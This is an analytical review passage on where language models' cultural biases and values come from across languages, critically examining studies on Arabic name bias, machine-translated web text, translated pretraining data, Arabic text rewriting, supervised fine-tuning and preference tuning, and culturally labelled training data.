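A model that understood the 250 Arab contexts would score close to 0%, but the models scored between about 40% and 65%. The study covered 16 models, including GPT-4 and several trained only on Arabic. Even the Arabic-only models had high scores, and most multilingual models scored higher. Putting a few Arab names in front of the sentence lowered the score for most models, but adding a marker for "Arab" had little effect.

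Naous and colleagues describe this as a preference for Western names, but scores around 50% mainly show that the models failed to use the context, since choosing at random would give the same score. The models scored about the same on sentences with no Arab context, which fits this reading. Other tests gave clearer evidence of bias. In stories that models wrote in Arabic, characters with Arab names were more often poor and those with Western names more often wealthy.

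To find out where the Western names came from, Naous and colleagues trained a simple model on each of six Arabic corpora. These models predict a word from the three words before it, using only how often each sequence occurs in the corpus. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western score, followed by those trained on international news and on a web crawl. The models trained on the two local news corpora and on a collection of tweets had the least Western scores. The researchers attribute Wikipedia's result to its many Arabic articles on Western subjects, and conclude that it may not suit developers who want a culturally aware model, at least without adjustment.

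Their own list of names shows the imbalance. Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, supplied Arabic labels for about 11,400 Western places but only about 1,100 Arab ones. The same imbalance would affect more of what a model learns in languages where Wikipedia makes up a much larger share of the available text than it does in Arabic.

Two problems make the ranking of the six corpora less certain. The test sentences came from Twitter, which probably helped the model trained on tweets, although the local news corpora did well without that advantage. The simple models also assign zero probability to sequences absent from their training text. If neither name in a pair occurred in the right place, the formula would count the pair as not favouring the West, so a corpus could get a low score just because it contained few of the names.

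A model can also learn foreign names from imported text without learning foreign values. Arabic articles about Ohio teach it the names of places there, but they rarely contain opinions on divorce or religion. A model could suggest beer after prayer because the word for beer appears so often in its training text, and still answer that drinking is wrong when asked. Imported content might help explain why the answers of the Arabic-trained AceGPT were still closer to Americans' than to Egyptians' in AlKhamissi's survey test, but nobody has traced those answers to particular sources.

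### Words with more than one meaning

Naous and Xu (2025) found in a follow-up study, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, that Western content in the training text is only part of the explanation. They expanded the list to 58,086 names and wrote every name and sentence in both Arabic and English, so they could give a model the same task in either language. In one task, the model had to read a passage and pick out the name of the dish, person or place in it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.3, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model.

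| | Arabic passage, Arab name | Arabic passage, Western name | English passage, Arab name | English passage, Western name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7 | 95.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Women's names | 63.4 | 77.4 | 99.9 | 99.1 |
| Sports clubs | 68.6 | 79.0 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| Food | 84.1 | 84.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Drinks | 82.7 | 78.2 | 99.1 | 97.7 |

The gap between Arab and Western names for places, women and sports clubs was more than 10 points in Arabic and at most about 3 in English. Several models also chose culturally suitable names more often in English than in Arabic, except for food and drinks. If the models simply knew too little about Arab culture, they should have had similar trouble in English.

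Naous and Xu trace much of the difference to words with several meanings. The dish makloube, for example, shares its name with an Arabic adjective meaning "flipped", whereas "lasagna" has only one meaning in Arabic. The names of many Arab towns are also ordinary words. In countries where this is common, Llama 3.3's accuracy on Arabic place names fell to 40–60%, but stayed near 90% for Western places, whose names are usually spelled out in Arabic letters.

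The models did best on names of medium frequency. They did poorly on names that occur fewer than ten times in a large web corpus, but accuracy in Arabic also dropped sharply for names that occur more than a million times, many of which are everyday words. A shortage of text would explain the poor results on rare names, but not the drop on common ones. More Arabic text would not obviously fix that drop, since it would also contain more of the everyday uses.

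Other languages in the training data make the problem worse. Persian, Urdu and several others use the Arabic script, so an Arab name can resemble an unrelated word in another language. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane looks like the Persian word for "weight". Models were worse at recognising Arab names whose spellings appeared more often in text in these languages. Hämmerl's group suspected a similar confusion between German and English words.

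Tokenizers also contribute. They give frequent words a single token, so a town and an everyday word with the same spelling share that token. Accuracy was lowest for names with one token. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which have more of these tokens, did badly on such names. One of these models was ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic. Some of the apparent Western bias of Arabic-only models may therefore arise because Western names are easier to recognise in Arabic script.

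These results do not rule out imported content as a cause. Naous and Xu used a public web corpus to estimate how often each name appears, and the models' training data may differ from it. They also tested whether models recognise names, and a model can misread the name of a dish without misjudging the customs around it. Researchers studying values should check whether ambiguous words in a translated survey question could explain an unusual answer.

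### Machine-translated pages

Text can also be foreign because someone translated it. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the best estimate of how much text is translated. The researchers started with pairs of matching sentences in 90 languages, which others had collected from web crawls between late 2017 and early 2020. They grouped all the versions of each sentence, so if "hello" matched a Spanish sentence in one pair and a Portuguese sentence in another, all three went into one group. This produced 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion groups.

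Of the sentences that had a translation, 57.1% belonged to a group with three or more languages. To estimate what share of the web has a translation, the researchers divided the number of sentences with a translation by the number of sentences in the crawls. The result was 9.4% for English and 17.5% for French, and they describe the share in lower-resource languages as large. They could not calculate it for the 36 smallest languages because they had no totals for them.

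A sentence that has a translation may be the original, or a person may have translated it, so Thompson and colleagues infer machine translation from quality. Sentence pairs from groups of translations in eight or more languages scored 6.2 points lower on an automatic quality measure than pairs that existed in only two languages, and the pattern held in all eight language directions they tested. Human translators would be unlikely to produce poor versions in so many languages at once. In the ten languages with the least text, the average sentence was in a group of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 in the ten with the most. They conclude that a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages is machine-translated.

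Some of their methods could exaggerate the amount. Pages often link to their own translations, so a crawl may contain a larger share of translated pages than the web does. The program that matched the sentences is also more likely to match machine translations than human ones. However, the makers of another corpus told the team that filtering out pages made with common translation plug-ins could remove most of their matched text in low-resource languages that have translation software. The finding does not extend to the smallest languages, because translation software does not cover them.

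The crawls are more than six years old, and no newer count of this kind appears to have replaced it. Translation software has since improved and chat models can translate too, so the share has probably grown, but better translations are harder to recognise. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tests programs that try to distinguish human from machine translations. Its test with low-resource languages uses only the four translation systems that also supplied the training examples, so it does not show how well the programs would recognise the output of other systems.

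The subject of translated text matters as much as its amount for the values a model expresses. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic for Thompson and colleagues. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of the sentences that existed in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more, while the shares of news, law and government fell. The team looked up 100 of the opinion sentences and found that most came from undemanding articles on subjects such as being taken seriously at work, making careful choices and deciding to be happy. These articles seemed to have been written in English and translated in bulk to earn advertising revenue.

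Such advice contains assumptions about work, family and the individual, and people often ask chat models for similar advice. A model that learned Swahili partly from these pages might therefore give Swahili speakers advice written for Americans. As with the Bible, training on the same content in many languages could make a model's answers more alike across those languages. Deduplication compares wording, so it would not remove translations of the same article. These effects are plausible, but Thompson and colleagues studied only the text and did not train models on it.

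### Training on translations

Some developers translate text on purpose because it is a cheap way to get more training data in a language. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested how well this works for Indonesian and Tamil. They trained models of three sizes on text originally written in each language, and other models on English text machine-translated into that language. They then gave the models trained on translations some further training on original text.

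By most measures, translated text was a good substitute for original text. Models trained on translations and then on a limited amount of original text predicted new text better than models trained on the same amount of original text alone. In Tamil, they even beat models trained on twice as much original text. In most tests of judging whether a passage is positive or negative and whether one sentence follows from another, they also matched or beat models trained only on original text.

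Recognising offensive language was different. The researchers fine-tuned each Indonesian model to classify messages as hateful, rough or clean, then tested it on messages in Indonesian. The table shows the average accuracy across the three categories, so guessing would give about 33%.

| | 124 million parameters | 355 million | 774 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 41.3 | 41.8 | 41.0 |
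| Translated text | 42.5 | 44.1 | 45.2 |
| Translated text, then original text | 47.6 | 49.5 | 48.3 |
| Original text only | 52.6 | 53.0 | 54.7 |

Pretraining on 2.9 billion tokens of translated text improved results by only 1 to 4 points over no pretraining. Adding 1 billion tokens of original Indonesian closed between a third and three fifths of the remaining gap. Velasco and Roque conclude that tasks requiring cultural nuance need more original text.

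Deciding what is offensive is closer to a value judgment than the other tasks are, but a model can also fail at it because its training text contained too few Indonesian insults. There was about a third less translated text than original text, and half of its English source was educational web pages, which are unlikely to contain many insults. A fairer comparison would match the amount and genre, for example by using equal amounts of translated English forum posts and original Indonesian ones.

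Velasco and Roque did not test the models' values, and they acknowledge that their focus on translation leaves out the transfer of cultural knowledge. Their models would suit such a test. A researcher could use fill-in-the-blank probes in Indonesian to compare the models trained on translations with those trained on original text, and check both against Indonesian survey results. If the models trained on translations gave more American answers, this would be direct evidence that a language's share of the training data can grow without the added text conveying local values. The experiment would also need a comprehension test, like those proposed earlier.

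### Rewriting Arabic text to fit chosen norms

A developer can also keep local text and change what it says. Liang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment at Pre-training! Towards Native Alignment for Arabic LLMs*, rewrote Arabic web text before training on it. GPT-4 first rewrote 10,000 passages, with instructions to correct the grammar, make the style consistent, remove advertisements and stray web addresses, and exclude anything "illegal or culturally offensive in Arabic contexts". The team then trained a much smaller model on these examples and used it to process 10 billion tokens.

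The team measured the result with ACVA, a benchmark meant to assess how well a model fits Arab culture, values and social norms. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 55.6 after fine-tuning on Arabic requests and answers. A version that had trained on the rewritten text before the same fine-tuning scored 66.6. Some or all of the 11-point difference may come from more training rather than from the rewriting, because the second version had also trained on another 100 billion tokens of ordinary text in several languages, including Arabic.

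The rise also depends on how the team ran the test. The table shows ACVA scores for the same kinds of model under different conditions.

| | Llama 3 | Llama 3 with extra training and rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned, no examples in the prompt | 55.6 | 66.6 |
| 8 billion parameters, not fine-tuned, examples in the prompt | 77.5 | 80.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, not fine-tuned, examples in the prompt | 83.7 | 82.6 |

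Before fine-tuning, and with a few worked examples in the prompt, the original 8-billion model scored 22 points higher than it did after fine-tuning without examples. Its knowledge of Arab culture and its values are unlikely to have changed that much, so a good part of the score must reflect how well the model handles the test's format. When the prompt included examples, the extra training added less than 3 points to this model's score. The larger model's score fell slightly, although it rose by about a point on another version of the benchmark.

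Even a reliable ACVA score would not show what values a model expresses. Each benchmark question needs a correct answer, and a well-read outsider can answer correctly about a custom without sharing it. To take two invented examples, "Do most Muslims fast during Ramadan?" tests knowledge, while "Is it wrong to eat in front of someone who is fasting?" requires the model to take a position. GPT-4 scored 84.1 on ACVA, higher than any of the Arabic models in the comparison, which would be surprising if the benchmark measured agreement with Arab values rather than knowledge.

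In a better-controlled experiment, Liang and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on 12 billion tokens of either original or rewritten Arabic. Training on the rewritten text made the model's answers more helpful and less harmful, as scored by GPT-4. But the team had translated the questions into Arabic from an English set of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Refusing to help with a crime is a value most cultures share, so a better score is little evidence that the answers moved closer to Arab values.

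Rewriting could even make the text less local. An American model generated the examples, a Chinese company's model did most of the rewriting, and both tasks required judgments about what Arabs would find offensive. The team also regards avoiding controversial issues as a safe strategy for language models. If the rewriting removed arguments between Arabic speakers about religion or the role of women, the training text would lose some of the best evidence of what they believe and where they disagree. A researcher could test this by giving the models trained on 12 billion tokens the questions that AlKhamissi's group asked its models. On questions where Egyptians hold strong views, rewriting should move the answers towards Egyptian ones if it made the text more local, or towards the middle of the scale if it mainly removed controversy.

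## Fine-tuning and preference data in each language

Most of the experiments described so far changed the text used in pretraining or soon afterwards. The models people use have also gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. If these later stages replaced any values a model had learned from web text, the amount and kind of that text in each language would matter little to users.

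### What supervised fine-tuning sets

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four models at regular intervals during post-training and measured the positions each copy took. They started from pretrained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their 550 test questions covered 11 topics, such as abortion, climate change and immigration. Each copy answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that an answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

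Supervised fine-tuning used either Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers written by a language model, or the English part of WildChat. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. That probability came within the margin of error of its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Training on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01, but raised that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

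The training examples had similar leanings. Among the WildChat examples related to the test topics, 72.3% were neutral, probably because the answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. In Alpaca, 67% were supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so a model can pick up positions from examples that nobody chose for their values. This could happen separately in each language if, for instance, a developer's Korean examples came from a cautious chatbot and its Turkish ones from volunteers with strong views. Bhatia and colleagues trained and tested only in English, so they could not check this.

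### Why ordinary preference data changes little

Bhatia and colleagues then preference-tuned the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used English datasets. The models' positions mostly stayed the same as after supervised fine-tuning. They found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually express similar values and differ in length, tone or style.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the three methods they tried, shows why this matters. For each pair of answers, it adjusts the model to increase a margin:

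margin = log [P_new(preferred) / P_start(preferred)] − log [P_new(rejected) / P_start(rejected)]

P_start is the probability of an answer before preference tuning, and P_new is its probability now. If both answers favour immigration, a general shift towards that view raises P_new for both and leaves the margin about the same, so the training has little effect on the model's position. If only the preferred answer favours immigration, the same shift increases the margin.

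To test this explanation, the researchers had a Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. When they swapped the labels, the model moved only part of the way towards opposition. PPO, an older method that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, changed support by at most 0.02. SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO, raised it by 0.15.

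Ordinary preference data has more than a slight effect on some topics. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised supportive answers on climate change by 0.27 and PPO raised them by 0.20. Both changes are larger than the 0.15 increase in support for immigration from Alpaca. On abortion, no change exceeded 0.13.

### Exaggerated majorities

In October 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, measured how closely a model follows the mixture of opinions in its post-training data. They took questions from surveys of Americans on which two groups gave different majority answers. The groups differed in party (200 questions), education (156) or religion (104). The researchers trained pretrained Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 models on eleven mixtures, in which between 0% and 100% of the examples gave one group's answer. They scored each model by:

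agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A model that reproduced a 70% mixture would score 0.7. On questions whose content had appeared in training, a group with a majority of the examples got an even larger majority of the answers. This exaggeration remained when the researchers used the probabilities of all the options, so it did not arise only because a model gives its most probable answer every time. It largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. On questions that had not appeared in training, the models also moved towards the majority group, but less far.

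The group compared five training sequences. All began with supervised fine-tuning, and some continued with DPO, GRPO (a method that samples several answers and rewards the better ones), or both. To see whether later training could undo a preference, the researchers first gave eleven copies of Llama 3.1 leanings that ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every copy back to an even balance when between 40% and 60% of the examples gave the Democratic answer. DPO with balanced data changed the copies' leanings only slightly, and a strongly partisan copy needed a clear majority of opposing examples to become balanced. Some copies stayed unbalanced after GRPO, whatever the mixture of examples.

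These results agree with Bhatia's on the main point, that supervised fine-tuning easily resets a model's positions and preference tuning preserves more of them. They also suggest a risk for languages with few example answers. If a handful of people write most of the examples in a language and 70% of them share an opinion, the model may express it more than 70% of the time. This is an extrapolation, because Liu and colleagues also worked only in English and with multiple-choice questions.

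Developers often save money by having one model write training examples for another, which can also pass on values. Liu and colleagues had partisan versions of Llama answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, which tested common sense, general knowledge and mathematics, and then trained smaller models on the answers. In every comparison, the smaller models leaned towards the same political side as the model that wrote their training data, although the data contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer who uses an English-centred model to write Swahili examples might therefore pass on some of that model's values, even if all the examples are about arithmetic.

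### What comes from pretraining

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked inside seven pretrained models and their post-trained versions to find out when models begin to distinguish five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they gave each model about 200 short scenarios and averaged the lists of numbers it used to represent them. They then subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction inside the model for that concern. To test the care direction, for example, they checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about care lay further along it than other posts.

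Before any post-training, every model showed a gap between the two groups of posts for all five concerns. The gaps ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped heavily. The effect of post-training varied by model. It widened the gap for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama 3.1 and the gap for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral, but narrowed all five gaps in the smallest Qwen 2.5. It changed little in the larger Llama 3.1.

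Pushing a model's internal state along one of these directions also shifted its answers to a moral questionnaire, in proportion to the push, in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. The study's scenarios and Reddit posts were in English, so it does not show whether a model draws the same distinctions in Hindi or Arabic.

Yu's result is compatible with the other two because recognising a moral concern is different from taking a position on it. A model can learn from web text to recognise arguments about loyalty. Supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand example answers can then teach it to favour or avoid such arguments, relying on its existing ability to recognise them.

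Fine-tuning may also change a model's answers a lot in each language without removing the differences between languages. Suppose a pretrained model supports a policy in 40% of its English answers and 60% of its Chinese ones, and fine-tuning on cautious examples lowers both figures by 20 points. The 20-point gap from pretraining would remain. In Waight's experiment, the effect of scripted Chinese news persisted after supervised fine-tuning on English examples.

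To test this idea, a team could fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on English examples, a second on a Chinese translation of the same examples, and a third on half of each. The team would ask all three the same questions in both languages before and after training. If the English examples shifted the model's Chinese answers as much as its English answers, the gap between the two languages would remain. If they shifted only the English answers, the gap would change, and developers would need separate examples for each language to control the values a model expresses in it.

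### How much culture the later data contains

*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) reports that text about how people live is much scarcer in post-training data than on the web. The researchers used Command A, a language model from Cohere, to label whether each of 5.6 million items from ten datasets was cultural, along with its subject, task and geographical location. Cultural items include a question about a festival, advice on greeting strangers abroad, a British user's opinion of Brexit and a question built around an ethnic stereotype. The table shows the percentage of cultural items in one dataset from each training stage, overall and for four subjects.

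| | Web text (CulturaX) | Supervised fine-tuning (Dolci) | Preference tuning (UltraFeedback) | Reasoning examples (OpenThoughts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 65.0 | 12.1 | 17.9 | 0.8 |
| Humanities and arts | 88.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 | 26.0 |
| Social sciences | 87.3 | 39.5 | 32.2 | 22.0 |
| Medicine | 30.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Mathematics | 18.3 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Sahu and colleagues describe a steady decline and attribute much of it to the growing share of mathematics, code and science. But overall, the preference data contains more cultural items than the fine-tuning data. The change in subjects also explains only part of the decline. Mathematics makes up 42% of the labelled Dolci items and under 0.1% of the web pages. If Dolci had the same mix of subjects as the web sample but kept its own percentage of cultural items within each subject, about 26% of its items would be cultural,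 which is twice the actual figure but still far below 65%.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the method. The researchers gave Command A whole web pages of up to 5,000 tokens, but only the users' prompts from the post-training data. A long page has more chances to mention a holiday or a local dish than a one-line request. The researchers reasonably assume that a prompt with cultural content gets an answer with cultural content, but a prompt without any can also get one. For example, a request for a bedtime story that doesn't name a country can still get an answer full of American customs.

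The labels are also imprecise. Agreement among three human annotators on the type of culture ranged from 0.24 to 0.57 depending on the language, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Command A's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 in traditional Chinese to 0.61 in Hindi. Errors of this size make small differences between datasets unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 65% to 12%.

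Datasets with more languages did not have a much higher percentage of cultural items, but they did mention more places. But in languages spoken in many countries, a few of those countries account for much of the cultural text. Among Spanish-language web pages with cultural content and an identifiable location, 31.5% are about Spain and 13.5% are about Mexico, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Among the equivalent Arabic pages, 18.7% are about Egypt and 10.8% are about Saudi Arabia.

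Most of the cultural items in every dataset state facts or merely mention something cultural, and few express opinions. The decline therefore mainly shows that models get less practice using cultural knowledge in post-training, without showing which opinions they lose.

### Training with cultural labels

Sahu and colleagues tried two ways of using their labels. For both, they made Dolci multilingual by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 other languages, which gave 3.1 million examples. They first fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual chat model with 3.35 billion parameters, on the 474,800 cultural examples. This barely changed scores on cultural tests and lowered accuracy in mathematics by 5 points.

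The other method kept all the examples and added the labels to them as text. During training, the researchers removed the labels from half of the prompts but kept some in the answers, so that the model learned to produce them itself. They compared a model trained this way with one trained on the same examples without labels:

| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (is this behaviour acceptable in a given country?) | 65.4 | 73.4 |
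| BLEnD (everyday knowledge about different cultures) | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Mathematics | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| General knowledge | 44.9 | 47.2 |

The labels added no facts about the cultures, which fits the lack of improvement on BLEnD. They may have helped the model recognise which country a question was about and use what it had already learned. The gains came without any new cultural text, which complicates the paper's argument that missing cultural data is the problem. The labels also covered subject, task and language, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these from the effects of the cultural labels.

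None of the tests measured the model's own position. NormAd comes closest, but like ACVA, the Arabic benchmark, it tests knowledge of norms rather than agreement with them. The examples were translations of the same English prompts, so they gave the model no new information about what speakers of each language believe.

### Matching answers to training text

When a model is fully open, researchers can search the data from every stage of its training for the wording of an answer. Farid, Lin and colleagues did this for the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025). They gave the model moral dilemmas in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Russian and Spanish and asked it to explain its judgments.

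The researchers used OLMoTrace, a tool that searches an index of the training data for word sequences that also appear in an answer. It joins overlapping sequences and retrieves the documents that contain them. The researchers then ranked these documents by relevance to the answer. Because each document belongs to a known dataset, they could see which training stage it came from. They traced 26,382 answers in English and 6,072 in Chinese, plus 970 from a smaller test that covered all five non-English languages.

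For English answers, 96.4% of the retrieved documents came from pretraining, 0.8% from a short intermediate stage and 2.8% from post-training. Answers in the other languages matched text from later stages more often. The difference was clearest for Russian, while pretraining remained the largest source for Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Spanish. The main web crawl supplied 72% to 78% of the documents for Arabic, Hindi and Spanish but only 18% for Russian.

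Farid and colleagues offer two possible reasons. OLMo 2's pretraining text is mostly English, so a larger share of its training text in another language may come from later stages. The later data also contains many step-by-step explanations, worded much like the ones the model had to write. If the second reason is right, the matches would show where the model learned to phrase an argument, which may not be where it learned the moral view.

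The uneven supply of text could produce the pattern without any special influence from post-training. If later stages held 40% of the Russian text in the training data but only 1% of the English text, and every passage were equally likely to match an answer, then 40% of the Russian matches and 1% of the English ones would come from later stages. To show that post-training has more influence in Russian, researchers would have to find more matches from post-training than its share of the Russian text predicts. The estimates for each language are also rough, because there are only 970 answers across five languages.

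A match does not show that a document caused an answer, as Farid and colleagues acknowledge. A common phrase can occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have produced it without being trained on the one the tool retrieved. Only about 3% of the words in the English answers belonged to matched passages, and correct answers had nearly the same overlap as wrong ones. The tool also misses text that influenced an answer without sharing its wording. An English argument that shaped a Hindi answer would leave no match, so the method cannot measure cross-language transfer. Most matched documents were in the language of the answer, but a search for identical words would find that anyway. Establishing causation would require retraining the model without the documents in question.

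The same paper compares the judgments of 13 open models with those of native speakers in each language. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi, where 1 would be perfect. This order roughly follows the amount of web text in each language, but it may reflect how well the models understand each language as much as their values. The best-performing model, Qwen 3.5, mostly justified its judgments by appealing to consequences in five of the languages, but appealed more to duty in Hindi.

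### Preferences from native speakers

Ordinary preference datasets contain few questions about local customs, and many of the non-English ones are translations. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers rated how well 31,700 answers, most of them written by nine language models, fitted local expectations, on a scale from 1 (poor) to 10 (excellent). The researchers then paired the best and worst answers to each question, which should give the clear contrast that Bhatia's group found missing from standard datasets.

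They used the pairs to preference-tune four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training data covered 1,513 questions in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese. They kept 150 questions per language for testing. GPT-4o scored the new answers by comparing them with human ones, and its scores had a 0.93 correlation with native speakers' scores. The table gives the average scores before and after training with DPO.

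| | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, but with 150 test questions the smallest gains could be noise. Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning works only if the model already has some knowledge of the culture, because Mistral started low and hardly improved. Llama doesn't fit this explanation well, since it also started low but gained the most in Chinese.

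Cultural preference data worked better than general data in Chinese and about as well in Arabic. In Chinese, Llama scored 4.89 with CARE and 4.16 with a translation of UltraFeedback. In Arabic, it scored 3.87 with CARE and 3.88 with UltraFeedback, though CARE had only about a third as many examples.

Supervised fine-tuning on CARE was less effective than preference tuning. It raised Llama's Chinese score by only 0.03 and lowered Qwen's from 7.29 to 5.40. This does not necessarily contradict Bhatia's finding that supervised fine-tuning has the larger effect. Bhatia's group fine-tuned models that had received no post-training and recorded any change of position. Guo's group started with finished chat models and measured the quality of their answers, which a small additional round of fine-tuning can easily damage.

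More pretraining in the language made a bigger difference than either. The researchers tested Swallow models, which are versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral given further pretraining on Japanese text and then fine-tuned on Japanese instructions.

| | Original model | Japanese version | Japanese version after CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.63 | 5.69 | 6.01 |
| Gemma 2 | 5.09 | 6.51 | 6.61 |
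| Mistral | 2.34 | 3.41 | 3.81 |

The Japanese training added 1.1 to 3.1 points, and preference tuning then added 0.1 to 0.4. Some of the first gain may come from the Japanese instructions rather than the continued pretraining, because the comparison doesn't separate the two.

These scores mostly measure cultural knowledge. CARE's questions cover dishes, proverbs, manners and things that local people take for granted. Some call for an opinion, and Llama's Chinese score on these rose from 4.16 to 5.90. But they call for an interpretation of something cultural, and the judge gives higher scores to answers that resemble the human reference. The main ratings also came from only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese annotators. Their ratings agreed closely with those of additional annotators who rated a sample of the answers, but two people cannot represent opinion across the Arab world on questions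 such as divorce.

### Training on survey answers

The most obvious way to bring a model closer to a population's values is to train it on that population's survey answers. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with training on Wikipedia articles about a culture and on descriptions of social norms from NormAd. They covered ten languages: Arabic (Iraq and Jordan), Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Greek, Korean, Portuguese (Brazil), Spanish (Argentina and Mexico) and Turkish.

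For each culture, the researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they could switch on or off. They then tested every adapter on 68,607 texts from all ten cultures, which it had to classify as offensive or not. If training had taught each adapter something specific to its culture, the Korean one should do best on Korean texts. The group measured this as:

distinctiveness = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter / best score of any adapter on that culture's texts)

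For example, if the Korean adapter scored 40 on Korean texts and the best adapter scored 50, Korean would contribute 0.8. The table shows the results for three chat models.

| Training text | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Norms | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Survey answers and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
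| Survey answers and norms | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that narrative text makes models more culturally distinct than survey answers alone do. The table supports this for all three models only when norms were added to the survey answers. Adding Wikipedia instead raised Llama's score slightly and lowered the other two, and combining all three sources did not help any model.

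The measure has a serious flaw. If all ten adapters behaved identically, each would match the best score on every culture's texts, and distinctiveness would be a perfect 1. Qwen's high values could therefore mean its adapters hardly differ. A better measure would compare each culture's adapter with the average of the other nine, so that identical adapters would show no advantage.

The accuracy of the classifications also depended on the model. Adding norms to the survey answers raised Llama's score from 29.6 to 40.9, but changed Gemma's and Qwen's by less than a point. Better instruction-following may explain some of the improvements. Before any training, 21.2% of Llama's replies were unusable, for example because they did not answer the question. Training on survey answers reduced this to 10.8%.

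The adapters had learned from World Values Survey answers, but the researchers did not test whether the adapters' own survey answers became more like those of people in each country. Judging whether a tweet is offensive requires some knowledge of local norms, but it reveals little about attitudes to religion or divorce. A team could use Liu's division between questions that appear in training and questions that don't, by training an adapter on half of the survey's questions and asking it the other half in the local language, without naming the country. If its answers moved closer to those of the population, the training would have changed its values beyond the answers it had memorised.
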